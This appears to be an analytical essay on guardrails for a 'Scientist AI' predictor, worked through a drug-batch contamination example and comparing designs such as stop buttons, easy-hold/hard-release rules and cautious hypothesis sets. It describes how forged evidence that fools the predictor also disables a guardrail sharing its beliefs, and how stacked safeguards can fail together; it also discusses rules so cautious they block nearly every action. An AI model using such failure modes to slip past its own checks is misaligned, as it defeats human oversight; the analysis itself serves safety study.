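The forgery in the last row has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a clean batch, though 3.4 would have been enough. The guardrail shares the predictor's beliefs, so the forgery that misleads the predictor also disables the guardrail. The 2025 paper suggests using another instance of the Scientist AI as a second guardrail when the stakes are high. That could catch errors that only one instance makes, but an instance trained on the same forged report would probably share the false belief.

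Small increases can also add up. Two actions that each raise the log-odds by 4.9 would both pass, although together they could multiply the odds of harm by about 18,000. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that releases that are acceptable individually might combine in this way, and they leave methods such as a running risk budget to future work. They also assume that withholding is the safe choice. If batch 12 is the only stock of a drug, a competitor can hurt the patients who need it with a false alarm that raises the predictor's estimate of harm enough to block the release.

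*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of that paper, says the safety case doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. None of the papers on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 included a test of such a guardrail.

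### Making caution easier than reassurance

A company can also make it easier to hold a batch than to release one. For example, any inspector could put a batch on hold, but releasing it would take a negative test on a fresh sample and signatures from two of five senior staff, who each have a signing key. If thefts are again independent and each key has a 1% risk of being stolen each year, the chance of a thief getting at least two keys in a given year is about 0.1%. The supplier would also have to corrupt the test. An inspector who makes a mistake could delay a clean batch, but she couldn't release a held batch on her own.

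False alarms accumulate under this rule because one objection is enough to hold a batch. If 20 inspectors examine every batch and each wrongly objects to 1% of the clean ones, independently of the others, the company will hold about 18% of its clean batches. A competitor could also delay shipments by stealing any one of the 20 inspectors' keys.

The asymmetry belongs in the company's actions, not in the predictor's beliefs. Suppose one inspector examines every batch, and the predictor counts her alarms in full but ignores her all-clears. It would assign a 48% chance of contamination to the 1.9% of batches she reports and leave the rest at 1%. Its estimates would average 1.9%, nearly twice the true rate. Also, neither direction of error is cautious for every purpose, since overestimating contamination could make a shortage of the drug more likely.

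An early plan for the Scientist AI built a similar asymmetry into how the AI would make decisions. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio proposed that an AI should reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicted it would cause major harm. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, any action that passes this test is safe. Including a false hypothesis at worst makes the system too cautious, but leaving out the true one can be disastrous. Bengio assumed that the training data was genuine and not consistently wrong, so his argument doesn't cover poisoned data.

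In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) formalize the idea. They compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that person's estimate.

To leave out implausible members, they rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory stays in the set if it holds at least a share s of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. They prove that if

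s < δ × the prior probability of the true theory,

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at every step. The highest estimate of harm in the set is then at least as high as the true theory's.

If batch 12 is contaminated, the true theory started with a probability of 1%, so a 95% guarantee requires s to be below 0.05%. Every other batch also starts with a 1% probability of contamination, so the company would have to hold all of them too until tests brought that probability below 0.05%.

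If the company gives up the guarantee and sets s at 5%, untested batches can ship. The new inspector's report, which raised the probability of contamination to only 8.3%, is then enough to hold the batch. An anonymous message from the channel where impostors send a tenth of the messages is also enough, because it raises the probability to 7.6%, so deceivers could stop shipments at will. To release a batch that the established inspector had reported, forged evidence would need a likelihood ratio of more than 17, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary guardrail.

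Bengio and colleagues tested the cautious rule in a simulated gambling game. An agent chose among ten levers for up to 25 turns, and the machine exploded if a payout exceeded a limit. With a very low s, the rule blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a high s, the agent died often. At intermediate settings, the rule did about as well as a simpler one that averaged the risk over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The 2024 paper's open problems include excessive caution and the difficulty of finding the most cautious theory quickly.

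Later versions moved towards averaging. The guardrail in the 2025 paper would block an action if the estimated risk passed a threshold, or if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety rules. The 2026 guardrail uses the predictor's ordinary probability of harm, in which a hypothesis with a weight of 1% counts for 1%. This guardrail's caution comes mostly from a low α.

The table compares the designs on the three threats.

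| Design | Forged report that contaminated batch 12 is clean | User's lie that clean batch 12 is contaminated | Inspector swaps batches 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on request | Batch 12 ships unless someone asks for a test | One wasted test | Test clears batch 12; batch 13 ships unless someone retests it |
| Assumption beside estimate | Own estimate is wrong; the conditional answer still works | Affects only the liar's own conditional answer | The reader has to choose between two figures |
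| Stop button | Batch 12 ships unless someone stops it | No effect without access to the button | Batch 12 waits; batch 13 ships |
| Guardrail | Batch 12 may ship | Batch 12 waits if the predictor believes the lie | Batch 12 waits; batch 13 ships |
| Easy hold, hard release | Can't release a batch already on hold | No effect without an inspector's key | Batch 12 waits for a test; batch 13 ships |

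### The case for combining them

A company could use all of these designs together. An inspector's signed report would trigger an immediate hold on the batch and a test of a fresh sample. Until the test result arrived, the system would show its estimates with and without the inspector's claim. The guardrail would check every shipment, including those no inspector had questioned. The company would release a batch on hold only after a negative test and two signatures.

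*AI Safety* (2026) argues for arrangements like this in general terms. It describes the Scientist AI and independent verification as complementary, and argues that overlapping guardrails give defence in depth. In the batch example, the company would hold all 90 contaminated batches that the inspector reported and wrongly release about one of them after testing. It would ship 98 of the 99 clean ones after a delay. The predictor's assessment of her reports would hardly matter. To ship a contaminated batch that she had reported, the supplier would have to corrupt the test and obtain two signatures. To get a clean batch destroyed, the competitor would need an inspector's key and a false positive from the laboratory.

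The case for this combination is strong where tests are cheap and delays do little harm. A report can be reliable enough to justify a test without being reliable enough to settle the matter, so the combination doesn't require the same level of trust for every decision. Mistakes on the side of caution are also easier to undo. Catching the ten contaminated batches that the inspector missed still depends on the predictor and on routine tests.

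### Where the trust goes

A critic can reply that the combination only shifts the company's trust from the inspector to the laboratory. The company also has to trust the people who hold the senior keys, choose α and define which outcomes count as harm. Only the tests give the predictor new evidence, which raises the limit on C + R. The other safeguards change what happens while the predictor is wrong.

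The safeguards may also fail together. Suppose a forger can fool the laboratory once in 100 attempts and the two signatories once in 100. If these failures are independent, a forged all-clear succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. But if the signatories approve whatever the laboratory reports, it succeeds once in 100, as often as it would without them.

A good track record can't rule out the first act of tampering, either. The 2024 paper compares a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records harm. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. When the recording first fails, the theory about records fits the data better, even though the other theory is right about harm. Likewise, a laboratory may have a perfect track record when someone first bribes it.

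Still, the company can guard against a false laboratory result in ways it can't guard against a false sentence in a document. It can send the laboratory some samples whose contents it already knows, lock up the originals and use a second laboratory for important cases. Where a good test exists, the combination can make true corrections succeed and most lies fail, though it adds a delay.

The critic's argument is much stronger for claims that nobody can check. For example, the inspector may report a broken seal on a container that has since been replaced, and the contamination may be in only a few vials that a sample would miss. The company can hold the batch on her word or ship it anyway. Suppose 90 of 189 such reports are true, destroying a clean batch costs one unit, and shipping a contaminated batch costs four. Acting on all the reports then costs 99 units and avoids a loss of 360. If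 impostors can add 1,000 false reports about clean batches, acting on all of them costs 1,099 units and still avoids a loss of only 360. The company then has to decide whose reports to act on, and it can't settle that by testing.
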